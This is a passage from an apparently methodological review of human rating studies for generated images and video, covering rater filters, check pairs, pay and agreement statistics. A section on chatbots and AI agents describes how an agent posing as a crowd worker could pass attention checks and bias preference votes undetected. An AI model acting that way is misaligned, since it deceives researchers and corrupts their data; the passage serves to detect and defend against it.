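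*Event-Driven Video Generation* also reports separate votes on faithfulness to the text, overall quality and dynamics, meaning how well things move. It introduces EVD, a small addition to an existing video generator that is meant to stop objects from moving before anything touches them or drifting after an action has ended. On 150 prompts about such interactions, EVD received 70.6% of the votes for faithfulness, 76.8% for quality and 80.3% for dynamics against the same generator without the addition.

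The method's largest lead was on motion, which it was designed to improve. On automatic measures, the appearance score rose only from 75.4 to 76.2, while the dynamics score rose from 78.9 to 94.8. The high vote for overall quality therefore probably reflects motion as well as appearance. Even if a plate looks good, a rater who sees it slide away by itself may not call the clip high quality.

The paper's table of EVD's share of votes against weaker versions of itself needs caution. The row for the full method lists 96.4% for dynamics. This cannot be EVD's share of votes against itself, which should be about 50%, and the caption does not explain it.

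Answers to several questions asked at once may not be independent, because a rater who has decided the left-hand clip is fake may give it low marks for everything. Asking about fakes can also change how people watch. In the single-viewing study, people trying to identify generated videos moved their eyes further between spots and spent less time on each than people who only had to describe the content. Leotta and colleagues' raters knew from the start that they had to look for fakes, so their answers about quality may differ from those of people who were simply watching.

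Researchers could give each question to a different group of raters and choose a display that suits it. One group could compare single frames for appearance, another could check rows of frames to see whether people and objects stay the same, and a third could watch the clips for motion. Motion would then not affect the answers about appearance, because those raters would see only still frames. This design needs about three times as many raters and wouldn't show which clip people prefer overall.

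An overall question is enough to choose between two finished models, since viewers will see appearance and motion together, but it is much less useful for improving a model. If RTN trained with the new method wins only 54.2% of the votes, its developers can't tell whether raters saw little difference or whether the new version flickered less but looked less sharp. A separate vote on motion would help them find out, preferably from raters who have not just been asked which clip is fake.

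## Who the raters are and how careless answers are caught

A web page records the same click whether the worker watched both clips or neither. Suppose a share r of the votes are random, and the remaining raters would give model A a preference score of p. On average, the study will measure:

measured score = (1 − r) × p + r × 50%

If a fifth of the votes are random, a true score of 70% becomes 66%. The better model still comes out ahead on average, but researchers need about 1.6 times as many votes to detect its lead as reliably. If a fifth of the votes behind RJGAN's 67.2% were random, the attentive workers preferred it about 71.5% of the time.

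Random votes from careless raters pull results toward 50%. This makes it harder to show that a new model beats an old one, but it makes the generator look better in a real-versus-generated test. If attentive raters find the fake in 90% of pairs and a fifth of all votes are random, the detection rate falls to 82% and the fooling rate rises from 10% to 18%. Researchers who hope to report a high fooling rate therefore have little incentive to look for careless raters.

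Random votes can even reverse a ranking if each generator has its own group of raters, as in HYPE. Suppose attentive raters would judge 20% of one generator's images to be real and 15% of another's. If 40% of the votes on the second generator are random and none of the votes on the first are, the second will appear to win by 29% to 20%.

### Which workers to admit

Otani and colleagues also tested several worker filters on Mechanical Turk, all on the same day. They used the set-up of their wording pilot, with 200 images and the more specific question. Three workers, all over 18, rated each image.

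| Workers admitted | Krippendorff's alpha for fidelity | Median time per task | Average for generated images | Average for photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5,000 completed tasks and at least 99% approval | 0.11 | 12 seconds | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| The same, in an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 16 seconds | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| The same, in an English-speaking country, after a short skills test | 0.37 | 20 seconds | 2.71 | 4.32 |
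| Masters | 0.53 | 25 seconds | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The least filtered workers took half as long as the Masters and scored the generated images more than a point higher. They gave high marks to nearly everything, including the photographs, whereas random clicking alone would have pulled both averages towards 3, the middle of the scale. In a forced choice, generous marks would cancel out, but these workers also saw less difference between the two kinds of image. Their averages were 0.97 points apart, compared with 1.93 for the Masters.

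A 99% approval rate mostly shows that requesters rarely rejected a worker's submissions, and Amazon automatically approved any that requesters didn't review. A worker could have clicked quickly through thousands of picture comparisons and kept a nearly perfect record, since most of these tasks had no right answer to check against.

The location filter gave the largest improvement, although Otani and colleagues note that workers commonly get around such filters with a VPN, a service that hides a computer's location. The filter may have helped because more of the remaining workers could read the instructions, or because it removed accounts whose owners only cared about speed. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. With the pilot's limit of 40 tasks per worker, as few as 15 people could have supplied all 600 ratings in a group, so a few careless workers could also have had a large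 effect.

*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports a similar increase in agreement for text. Workers on Mechanical Turk checked the labels of film and product reviews, first under an existing procedure and then under a stricter one that admitted only people from six English-speaking countries with at least 500 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate. On another scale where 0 means chance-level agreement, agreement rose from 0.13 to 0.46 for film reviews and from 0.01 to 0.56 for product reviews. The researchers made four changes at once, so the filters may account for only part of the increase.

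Otani and colleagues chose Masters for their main study. That option disappeared with Mechanical Turk, so researchers now have to rely on another platform's screening or test the workers themselves.

### Entry tests

The skills test in the table had only three simple questions. It improved agreement on how well images matched their captions, from 0.26 to 0.40, but did not improve agreement on fidelity. It also made recruitment much slower.

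Zhou and colleagues used a much longer test for HYPE. Candidates labelled 50 photographs and 50 generated images with no time limit, and had to get at least 65% of each kind right, so someone who called everything fake would fail. They put the chance of passing by guesswork at one in a thousand, based on 65 correct answers out of 100. The rule is stricter than that, because it requires at least 33 correct answers out of 50 for each kind, which a guesser would manage about once in 3,700 attempts.

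HYPE tests people in advance because earlier research had found this more effective than cleaning the data afterwards. But the test selects for skill as well as attention. A careful person who is right about 60% of the time on both real and generated images would pass only about 6% of the time. HYPE's scores therefore come from people who are fairly good at spotting fakes, and the general public would probably make more mistakes.

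This problem gets worse as generators improve. In the 2026 study of crisis videos, reviewers were right about only 60.3% of generated clips, so a 65% rule applied to similar material would turn away many honest raters. Zhou and colleagues noted that the threshold should depend on the generators in the test and on how discerning the raters need to be. Researchers who only want to exclude inattentive people can use older, obviously flawed images. A rater who passes may still become careless later, which is one reason HYPE also paid a bonus for each correct answer.

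### Training and feedback

Zhang and colleagues found that most of the video studies they surveyed used raters the researchers had recruited directly, often without pay, rather than through a platform. Only eight papers reported training such raters, and only two measured whether raters agreed with each other.

They then tested what training would change. Three groups compared pairs of generated videos: Masters from Mechanical Turk, untrained people recruited by the laboratory, and laboratory recruits who had first studied instructions and worked examples. The crowd workers had received the same training. In a pilot of 200 pairs, alpha for video quality came out as follows:

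| Raters compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers and untrained laboratory recruits | 0.185 |
| Crowd workers and trained laboratory recruits | 0.411 |
| Crowd workers among themselves | 0.451 |

Trained recruits also agreed with each other more than untrained recruits did (0.339 versus 0.224). The trained recruits and the crowd workers ranked the five video generators in the same order, while the untrained recruits ranked them differently.

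Zhang and colleagues conclude that the untrained recruits had mostly misunderstood the criteria. That is plausible, but the crowd workers and the trained recruits had learned from the same examples, so we would expect them to agree. The experiment shows that training gets people to apply a common standard, which here covered beauty as well as realism, but not that viewers outside the study share it.

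Feedback can change raters' judgements even more. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) asked Mechanical Turk workers to tell generated images from real ones. The results changed "drastically" when workers learned about their mistakes, because they got better at spotting flaws and the same generator then looked worse.

In the same study, crowd workers correctly labelled 78.7% of a mixture of real and generated images only 32 pixels wide, while the researchers got more than 95% right. Salimans and colleagues suggest that the workers were unfamiliar with such images or not motivated enough. If carelessness alone explained the gap, more than a third of the workers' answers would have to have been random. Unfamiliarity therefore probably played a large part. The researchers had also spent months with the output of such models and knew what to look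 for.

The right figure depends on what it will be used for. A study of whether a picture in a news feed would fool people needs raters who haven't been trained to spot fakes. Trained raters suit a developer looking for a model's remaining flaws, or a newsroom that employs people to check photographs.

Training can also favour one model over another. If the practice examples all come from a generator that produces warped hands, raters will learn to look at hands and may miss another model's mistakes in the background. Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing the fakes in their entry test equally from several generators. Raters also become stricter over time when feedback continues during the main test, so researchers should mix the models throughout the session.

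### Check pairs

Workers' attention can fade after the initial filters and training, so Goetschalckx and colleagues put 20 check pairs into every series of 100 pairs. They made the fakes in these pairs easy to spot by giving the generator extreme random inputs, which tend to produce distorted pictures. They blocked workers who got fewer than 65% of the check pairs right and left the failed series out of the analysis. New workers first did 20 practice pairs with feedback.

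A worker who guesses every time has about a 13% chance of passing by getting at least 13 out of 20 right. A worker who pays attention to half of the pairs and guesses on the rest would get about 75% of obvious pairs right and have about a 90% chance of passing.

Raising the threshold to 16 out of 20 would cut a guesser's chance of passing to about 0.6%. It would exclude few honest workers if they get 95% of the check pairs right, but it could exclude more if some of the distorted pictures are harder to recognise than the researchers think, so it makes sense to try the check pairs on a few careful people first.

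*Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) describes a similar safeguard in a study of generated faces. In one task, workers chose which of two images was more likely to be fake. They first saw practice examples with the answers explained. The researchers discarded all responses from any worker who then got fewer than eight hidden check questions right.

Check pairs can also help to estimate how much careless answers distort the results. If workers get 90% of obvious pairs right, about a fifth of their answers are probably random, and a measured preference score of 66% suggests a true score of 70%. This assumes that people pay as much attention to the ordinary pairs as to the checks. An obviously broken picture may get the attention of someone who would otherwise have clicked without looking, and then the estimated share of random answers is too low.

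Workers can also learn to recognise the checks or tell each other about them. Zhou and colleagues told all their raters that half of the images were fake, because workers would otherwise have figured this out and shared it on forums, giving some raters an advantage. Workers could also share details of a small, fixed set of check pairs, so researchers should vary the pairs.

### Repeated pairs

In a model-versus-model test, researchers can look for careless raters without adding questions that have a known right answer. They show each pair twice with the sides swapped and check whether the rater chooses the same item both times. Chong, Shen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Interactive Optimization of Generative Image Modeling using Sequential Subspace Search* when they compared two tools for editing generated faces. Workers judged which of two edited faces better matched a reference picture,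 in 16 comparisons that were each shown twice.

Chong and colleagues dropped every answer that changed between the two showings, and all the answers of workers who were inconsistent in more than a quarter of the comparisons. A worker who always clicks on the left fails this test, because the pictures swap sides between showings. A worker who guesses has about a 4% chance of passing.

Honest raters also give inconsistent answers when the items are similarly realistic. Suppose a rater sees the same pair twice and each time, independently, has a 70% chance of choosing model A and a 30% chance of choosing model B. They will choose A twice in 49% of cases and B twice in 9%. If the researchers keep only the consistent answers, A's preference score rises from 70% to about 84%.

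This is an extreme case, because people often have stable preferences or remember what they chose before. But the bias always favours the model that is ahead, much as discarding ties does. The 77% preference that Chong and colleagues report for their tool may be somewhat too high for this reason. Researchers can avoid the problem by using repeated pairs only to identify careless workers and keeping every vote from the workers who pass.

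Repeating pairs to check a rater's consistency may not work if two models are nearly equal. A careful rater who chooses model A's output 55% of the time will contradict themselves on almost half of the repeated pairs, about as often as someone who is guessing. The repeated pairs should therefore include some with a clear difference.

### Limits on each worker

A cap on the number of tasks per worker limits the harm that one careless worker can do, though it doesn't catch careless workers. Otani and colleagues raised their cap from 40 tasks in the pilot to 250 in the main study, where 148 workers gave 15,000 ratings, so one worker could contribute at most 1.7% of the total. Zhang and colleagues also set a cap of 250 and had 76 crowd workers.

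The same cap of 250 votes per worker would do little in a small study. In a comparison with 640 votes, like those of Dandi and colleagues, one worker could cast 39% of them. A cap of 40 would ensure that at least 16 people took part, but more workers would then have to learn the task, and their first few answers may be their least reliable.

Caps work only if each account belongs to a different person. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning*, checked for duplicate participant numbers and blocked repeat submissions from the same browser. They acknowledge that the block would not have stopped someone who switched browsers or devices.

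### Written attention checks and keeping everyone

Lee and colleagues recruited 100 people through CloudResearch Connect to judge videos from a program they had developed to simulate moving crowds. In one part, participants chose which of two crowds better followed a stated aim, such as gathering at a fountain. In another, they labelled how pedestrians reacted to a robot. Each part included an attention check in which the videos were identical and on-page instructions specified exactly which answers to give.

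Someone who clicked at random would pass both checks about once in 54 attempts. But the checks show only that a participant read the instructions, not that they watched the videos. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by locking the buttons until every video had played for five seconds, or to the end if it was shorter. Some of the crowd videos lasted more than a minute, so participants could still answer after only a small part of them had played.

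They then reported the results for all 100 participants, whether or not they had passed the checks. This is sensible because one failed check may be a momentary lapse, and researchers who decide whom to exclude after seeing the votes can choose the rule that gives the result they want.

The risk of keeping every rater depends on what the study claims. Lee and colleagues claim that viewers preferred their crowds to a rival's, and random votes weaken that result by pulling the score towards 50%. If a study claims that people can't tell generated videos from real ones, keeping careless raters would make the claim look stronger than it is. Such a study should publish its result both with and without the careless raters.

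Removing careless raters afterwards can bias the results if researchers use the main questions to identify them. Excluding raters who disagree with the majority necessarily increases agreement. Dropping those who mistake many fakes for real lowers the fooling rate, even if they looked carefully and could not see the difference. Researchers can avoid this circularity by using separate check pairs and writing the exclusion rule in advance.

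Pollsters have a similar problem with people who give false or careless answers to online surveys. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) found that removing these respondents generally improved the data, but that no single method did so reliably. This fits the weaknesses of the checks used in picture studies. For example, repeated pairs catch a person who always clicks left, while a locked button slows down someone who would have answered before the clip finished.

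### Chatbots and AI agents

Until recently, researchers could assume that a careless answer came from a person. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved*, measured how often workers on one research platform get help from a chatbot. The study surveyed 2,500 workers. It also collected ChatGPT histories donated by some weekly users and matched them to those users' records on the platform, which covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies.

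Only one in eight of the surveyed workers admitted to ever using AI in a study, whereas 68% of those who donated their histories had done so. Yet they had used it in only 1% of submissions, and this share did not detectably increase over more than three years. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions.

These figures are more reassuring than many researchers might expect. If 1% of votes were random, a true preference score of 70% would fall only to 69.8%. But the figures may be too low, because people who donate their chat histories may be more honest than those who refuse, and the histories would not show help from other chatbots. Because the use is so concentrated, a small study could also recruit several heavy users by chance.

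Researchers almost always paid for the AI-assisted submissions, even when their instructions had prohibited AI, and approved them about as often as other work. A worker's approval rate therefore identifies chatbot users no better than it identified hasty workers on Mechanical Turk.

Workers probably use chatbots less for picture comparisons than for essay questions. A worker who wants to save time can click at random in a second, while copying two images into a chatbot takes much longer, and two video clips longer still. But Guntuku found that half of the assisted submissions involved fixed answers, which the platform's detector for AI-written text does not cover. Entry tests and bonuses for correct answers could also give workers a reason to ask a chatbot which picture is fake.

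An AI agent that operates the web page by itself removes the extra effort. It could read a written attention check, recognise an obviously broken picture and choose the same item when the sides are swapped, so it might pass every test described above. Its votes could also do more harm than random ones. Suppose people are evenly split between two models, but a tenth of the votes come from copies of one agent that always picks model A. A's preference score would then be 55%. If that tenth were random instead, A's score would average 50%. The copies would also agree with each other, which would make the data look more reliable.

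Platforms have started to look for agents by their behaviour on the page. According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, the company verifies participants' identity documents and offers "bot authenticity checks", which combine more than 20 signals, including mouse movements, clicks and pace. These checks work with any type of question, including picture comparisons. Prolific's other detector looks for text copied from a chatbot, so it works only on free-text answers and can't check forced choices. An identity check shows that a real person opened the account, but not who or what is using it during a study.

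Prolific says that the bot checks were 100% accurate in its own tests. For eligible studies published after 31 March 2026, it gives researchers credits worth twice the cost of each submission that the checks flag as likely to come from an agent. The conditions exclude any submission that the checks did not flag, even if the researcher has other evidence, although Prolific promotes the offer as a refund for agents that its checks miss. The company also warns that the checks can wrongly flag people who use assistive technology.

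The guarantee covers only studies built with one of four supported survey tools. Many realism tests run on the researchers' own web pages because they need synchronised video players or exact exposure times. Lee and colleagues, for instance, built their own site, so a similar study on Prolific would not qualify. Researchers who use their own pages can record mouse movements and answer times themselves, though a well-designed agent could imitate both.

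Researchers can also show the same pairs to a smaller group of people they have invited personally. The study of restored film used both crowdsourced and invited raters, and the two groups' results matched closely. If they had disagreed, it would have been harder to know which group to trust, since invited raters may know more about video than the average viewer.

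## What raters are paid and what payment changes

Dandi and colleagues paid workers three cents per task, whether they chose a clip after two seconds or watched both clips several times. Most realism studies also pay per task, so a worker's hourly earnings depend on how long each task takes.

### From cents per task to an hourly wage

The conversion is simple:

hourly wage = pay per task × 3,600 / seconds per task

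In their main study, Otani and colleagues paid $0.05 for each picture a worker rated. The median task took 18 seconds, which works out to $10 an hour. On a second set of prompts the median was 14 seconds, or about $12.90 an hour. Half of the tasks took longer and so paid less per hour. A worker who needed 30 seconds per picture earned $6 an hour.

Workers in their pilot earned $0.04 per task. The least consistent workers took a median of 12 seconds, so they earned about $12 an hour. The most consistent, the Masters, took 25 seconds and earned $5.76 an hour, less than half as much. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) warn that flat rates can be unfair when people need very different amounts of time.

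Dandi and colleagues paid workers three cents per pair. To earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, a worker had to finish each pair in under 15 seconds. Many may have managed this, since the clips lasted less than a second, but the paper doesn't report how long workers took. A worker who took 30 seconds per pair would have earned $3.60 an hour.

Paying raters more would have cost little. If they took 20 seconds to judge each pair, a wage of $12 an hour would have come to 6.7 cents per vote. At that rate, the 640 votes in one comparison would have cost $42.67 instead of $19.20, and all six comparisons together would have cost about $141 more, before Amazon's fees.

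*AbsoluteDegradation*, the 2026 study of restored film, paid raters from Prolific an average of £11.60 an hour, which was above the platform's recommended rate. The median rater took six and a half minutes to judge 15 pairs, so the pay was roughly £1.26 in total, or 8.4p per vote. The instructions told raters to expect about ten minutes. If everyone received the same amount, someone who took that long earned about £7.60 an hour.

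### What a flat rate rewards

Under a flat rate, working more carefully takes more time but earns no extra money. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) point out in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* that a worker does better financially by doing the minimum acceptable work and moving on to the next task. Raising the rate does not remove this incentive, because careless workers also get the higher rate.

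Fear of rejection, by contrast, makes workers more careful, because rejected work goes unpaid and lowers their approval rate. According to Krishna and colleagues, workers examine even straightforward tasks closely in case they have missed a catch.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tested how much the fear of not being paid matters. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $0.50 to find spelling mistakes in an article to which they had added 20. Some workers were told they would be paid if they found at least one. These workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average than workers given no such promise. Ho and colleagues conclude that workers treat even ordinary flat pay as partly dependent on quality.

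In model-versus-model tests, no answer is wrong. Dandi and colleagues asked workers to choose the clip "that appears more realistic to you". The wording is accurate, but some workers may have concluded that nobody could reject their answer, and so had less reason to look closely.

### Paying for correct answers

Researchers can pay for accuracy in a real-versus-generated or single-item test. Zhou and colleagues paid $1 for HYPE's entry test, then two cents for each image a rater labelled correctly. They put the typical wage at $12 an hour. But raters in the untimed test took about ten minutes to label 100 images, for a bonus of at most $2, so only someone who labelled every image correctly would have earned that rate.

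The published error rates show what the bonus alone would have paid for the small CelebA faces:

| Generator | Correct labels | Bonus for 100 images | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 96.2% | $1.92 | $11.54 |
| BEGAN | 90.0% | $1.80 | $10.80 |
| ProGAN | 59.7% | $1.19 | $7.16 |
| StyleGAN, with truncation | 49.3% | $0.99 | $5.92 |

Raters who judged images from the best generator would have earned about half as much as those who judged the same number from the worst. This scheme therefore pays less as generators improve, unless researchers raise the bonus or add a guaranteed base payment.

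The bonus also gives raters little financial reason to take their time. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, accuracy was about five percentage points higher when people could look for five seconds instead of one. At two cents per correct label, the four extra seconds are worth a tenth of a cent, or 90 cents an hour. A worker trying to earn the most would answer quickly and move on to another task, though a bonus per label may still encourage people to try harder.

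One alternative is a larger bonus for reaching a target, such as $1 for getting 80% right, but the target has to be within reach. When Ho and colleagues offered $1 for finding every mistake that other workers had found, the workers did not do significantly better than those with no bonus. If a generator's pictures are nearly indistinguishable from photographs, even an 80% target may be too hard to reach.

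### Bonuses when no answer is correct

Researchers who compare two models can't pay for correct votes, but they can mix in check pairs with known answers and pay a bonus for getting those right. Ho and colleagues did something similar with speech recordings. They told workers that five of their ten transcriptions would be checked against known answers, and that they would earn a bonus if enough of the words were right.

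A bonus for correct answers on check pairs gives raters a reason to look at every pair, as long as they can't tell which pairs are checks. But it mainly rewards them for finding obvious faults. A rater can look just long enough to spot a badly distorted face, and guess when both faces look good. Harder check pairs would require more care, but they would also teach raters to look for the faults the researchers chose.

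Raters can also be paid for agreeing with each other. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 financial, social and mixed schemes on Mechanical Turk. Workers did best when their pay depended on anticipating their peers' answers. One of the two leading schemes penalised disagreement. The other, the "Bayesian Truth Serum", rewards answers that prove more common than people predicted, so that in theory raters do best by answering honestly, even if they are in the minority. Each scheme added almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08, according to the researchers' summary in Boing Boing, *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011).

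Those questions had correct answers, so anticipating what others would say could bring workers closer to the truth. In a preference test, a simple bonus for agreement pays people to hide an unusual opinion. Suppose 60% of raters prefer model A. If a random fifth of all raters ignore their own preference and vote for A because they expect it to win, its preference score rises to 68%, and raters agree with each other more often. If raters expect others to choose the sharper picture, the votes may measure sharpness instead of realism.

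A decent flat rate with a bonus on check pairs seems safer for a model-versus-model test than a bonus for agreement. It may not improve judgements of close pairs, but it gives raters no reason to misreport their preferences.

### Does better pay improve the answers?

In the best-known experiment on pay, Mason and Watts (2009) found that people who were paid more for the same work did more of it but were no more accurate. One task, as The Pennsylvania Gazette describes it, was to put shuffled traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, back in order. People on higher pay also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others.

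The payment scheme mattered more than the amount paid. A quota, which pays for reaching a set target, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

Yin and colleagues asked workers to find five small differences between two pictures. Each worker did two rounds, earning one cent per round plus a bonus for finding all five. Workers did about equally well whether the bonus was 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents, but changing it between rounds affected their performance. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 0.3 differences more than those whose bonus stayed at 4. Workers whose bonus dropped from 32 to 4 cents fell 0.76 differences behind those whose bonus stayed at 32.

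The study had no group without a bonus, so it cannot show whether offering one helped. It suggests, however, that researchers should not change the pay partway through a realism test. If raters judged one model's pictures before a pay cut and another's afterwards, the second model might fool more raters just because they were trying less hard.

Ho and colleagues included the missing comparison. They showed workers 20 pairs of pictures, ten of them identical and ten with minor differences, and asked whether each pair matched. They invited 200 workers to each of four versions:

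| Version | Base pay | Extra pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pay | $0.50 | None | Fewest correct answers |
| High pay | $1.50 | None | Better than low pay |
| Surprise | $0.50 | $1 for everyone, announced after they accepted | Better than low pay |
| Bonus | $0.50 | $1 for at least 80% correct | Better than all the others |

Higher flat pay helped in Ho and colleagues' study, contrary to Mason and Watts' result. Ho and colleagues suggest that their workers did not know how good their answers had to be, so higher pay gave them more reason to make sure the requester would accept the work. In earlier studies, the tasks were often easy or the instructions made the standard clear.

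In the spelling task, making workers earn the bonus also saved money. Workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average whether they all received an extra dollar or had to earn it by finding 75% of the mistakes others had found. Paying everyone the extra dollar cost $1.50 per worker, while paying only those who earned it cost $0.97. A five-cent bonus made little or no difference.

Bonuses had little or no effect on two other tasks. Workers copying out handwriting got 95.2% of the words right without a bonus, which left little room for improvement. Workers transcribing heavily accented speech got only 75.4% right, but a bonus didn't help them either, probably because they could not understand the other words even with more effort. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses improve work only when more effort produces better answers. They recommend running a small pilot at a flat rate to see whether people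 who spend longer on the task do better.

Judging realism appears to meet this condition up to a point, since Kamali and colleagues' participants did better with more time. But none of these pay experiments asked people to judge realism, and choosing which of two generated clips they prefer is even less like a task with right answers. Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021) later hired 359 workers on Mechanical Turk and found that neither the level of pay nor raises had a substantial effect on performance (*Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*).

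Even if higher pay makes raters more careful, it may not be the cheapest way to get a precise preference score. With a fixed budget, doubling the pay halves the number of votes. If a fifth of the votes had been random and the higher pay made every vote careful, each new vote would be worth about 1.6 old ones, but it would have to replace two. Doubling the pay would break even only if about 29% of the votes had been random before and none were afterwards. This calculation doesn't apply to a fooling rate, because collecting more votes does not correct the bias from random ones.

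### The case for a minimum wage

The argument for fair pay holds even if higher pay doesn't improve the data. Many crowd workers do these tasks mainly for the money, and some live on it. Platforms usually classify them as independent contractors, so minimum-wage laws generally do not protect them. Researchers can therefore legally pay them much less an hour than the minimum wage they would have to pay a laboratory assistant. A common proposal is to pay crowd workers at least the minimum wage in the place where the researchers work.

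Workers can turn down bad tasks, but they often can't tell in advance how long a task will take. They may also need a long record of completed work before better-paying requesters will admit them. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) estimates that workers on Mechanical Turk spent about 2.25 months of full-time effort on poorly paid tasks to qualify for better ones. A filter such as the 5,000 completed tasks required in Otani and colleagues' pilot relied on this earlier work, even if the study itself paid well.

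The simple formula also leaves out unpaid time. Workers have to find tasks, read instructions and wait for videos to load, and they may take entry tests they fail. If a quarter of their working time is unpaid, a nominal $10 an hour becomes $7.50. If requesters also reject 5% of their work, their pay falls to about $7.13 an hour, below the US federal minimum wage.

Rejection is especially hard to justify in a model-versus-model test. Someone who prefers the less popular clip may have looked at both carefully, and refusing to pay them penalises an honest opinion. Researchers can leave suspicious votes out of the analysis and still pay for them. This costs only a few cents per vote and does not damage the approval rate of someone who was careful but unlucky on the check pairs.

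To set a fair price, researchers need to know how long the task takes, and their own guesses are often too low. *Fair Work* (Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein, 2019) introduced a script for Mechanical Turk that asked workers how long they had taken, combined their answers and automatically paid a bonus if the wage was below the minimum. Its estimates were more accurate than the requesters' own. Researchers on other platforms can time a pilot and top up the pay if the main study takes longer.

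Most papers on generated images do not disclose what raters earned, although Otani and colleagues cite an ethical standard that recommends reporting basic figures on time and pay. Readers need both to work out the hourly wage. *AbsoluteDegradation* gives the hourly rate and the median time for its Prolific raters. Dandi and colleagues paid three cents per video task, but the only time they give is the two-minute limit. A rater who used the full two minutes on each task would have earned 90 cents an hour.

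## Agreement between raters and the statistics of the votes

Dandi and colleagues reported each model's share of the votes. They did not report how often the five workers who judged a pair agreed, or test whether chance could have produced the margins. Both matter for a close result like RMoCoGAN's 54.8% on near-infrared faces. Agreement also affects the test, because the more workers agree about a pair, the less information each extra vote on it adds.

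### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is how often raters give the same answer. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that turn videos into interactive simulations, three raters judged each of 81 comparisons. They could prefer either video or treat the two as equal. All three agreed on 31 comparisons, while three people choosing at random would agree on only about nine. If there were only two answers to choose from, they would agree on about 20.

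Krippendorff's alpha corrects for lucky agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

In a forced choice, the observed disagreement Dₒ is the chance that two votes on the same pair of clips differ. Dₑ is the chance that two votes drawn at random from the whole study differ. For ratings on a scale, the same formula can give large differences more weight than small ones.

Suppose three raters compare models A and B on four pairs of clips, in two different studies:

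| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Total votes | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | AAA | AAB | ABB | BBB | 6 for A, 6 for B | 0.39 |
| Second study | AAA | AAA | AAB | ABB | 9 for A, 3 for B | 0.19 |

Both studies have two unanimous pairs and two that split two to one. When three votes split, two of the three comparisons between raters are disagreements, so Dₒ is (0 + 0 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.33, in both studies. In the first study, Dₑ is 2 × 6 × 6 / (12 × 11), or 0.55. In the second, it is 2 × 9 × 3 / (12 × 11), or 0.41, because most votes are for A, so two random votes are more likely to match. The raters agreed equally often in both studies, but alpha is about half as high in the second.

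Alpha also depends on how researchers label the votes. If all raters see a pair in the same arrangement, researchers can enter the votes as "left" and "right" instead of "A" and "B". Suppose model A was on the left in pairs 1 and 3 of the second study and on the right in the others. The same votes then count as seven for the left and five for the right, and alpha rises from 0.19 to 0.37. A paper that reports alpha for a paired test should therefore state which labels it used.

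### What a low alpha can mean

Careless raters lower alpha, and so does a vague question that lets people apply different standards. But if two models are equally good on every pair, each vote is close to a coin toss, and alpha is near zero even with careful raters and a clear question.

Alpha can be near zero even when one model is much better than the other. Suppose every rater has a 90% chance of choosing model A on every pair. Two raters then agree on a pair 82% of the time, but two votes from different pairs match just as often, so alpha is zero. Alpha measures whether raters agree on which pairs A wins and which it loses, and here A is equally likely to win every pair.

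Other evidence can help separate the causes of low agreement. If raters agree on check pairs but not on ordinary ones, the models are probably close. If they disagree on both, they may be careless or have misunderstood the task. Raters who choose the same clip when they see a pair again, but disagree with each other, are probably using different criteria. Measuring each rater's consistency takes a fair number of repeated pairs, and *Video2World* gave each rater only one.

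Low agreement also need not upset a ranking, because individual differences largely cancel out in an average. Otani and colleagues had workers rate four image generators, all from 2022 or earlier, on three sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Alpha for fidelity | Stable Diffusion | GLIDE | CogView2 | LAFITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO Captions | 0.41 | 3.09 | 2.56 | 2.19 | 1.77 |
| PartiPrompts | 0.21 | 3.05 | 2.71 | 2.34 | 1.93 |
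| DrawBench | 0.13 | 2.87 | 2.67 | 2.27 | 1.82 |

The models rank in the same order each time, even on DrawBench, where agreement between workers was barely above chance. Each DrawBench average combines 600 ratings, three for each of 200 images. However, Stable Diffusion's lead over GLIDE shrank from 0.53 points on COCO Captions to 0.20 on DrawBench, so the order of those two is less certain there.

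Agreement also varies with the question. Alpha among the crowd workers who compared generated videos for Zhang and colleagues was 0.45 for video quality, 0.37 for consistency over time, 0.30 for personal preference, 0.25 for motion and 0.18 for ethical standards. Alpha for ethics between crowd workers and untrained laboratory recruits was −0.06, slightly worse than chance. On motion, the crowd workers agreed more with trained recruits (0.34) than with each other. This odd result may be noise, since these figures come from a pilot of 200 pairs and have no published margins of error.

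### Testing a narrow win

If two models are equally good and every vote is independent, the preference score varies around 50% with a standard error of √(0.25 / n), where n is the number of votes. For 640 votes, that is 1.98 percentage points. RMoCoGAN's 54.8% is 4.8 points above even, or 2.4 standard errors (z = 2.4). Equal models would produce a z beyond ±1.96 only 5% of the time, so the result is significant by the usual convention.

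But the votes are not independent, because five workers judged each pair. If RMoCoGAN happened to produce a good face and MoCoGAN a badly distorted one, all five votes probably went the same way. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

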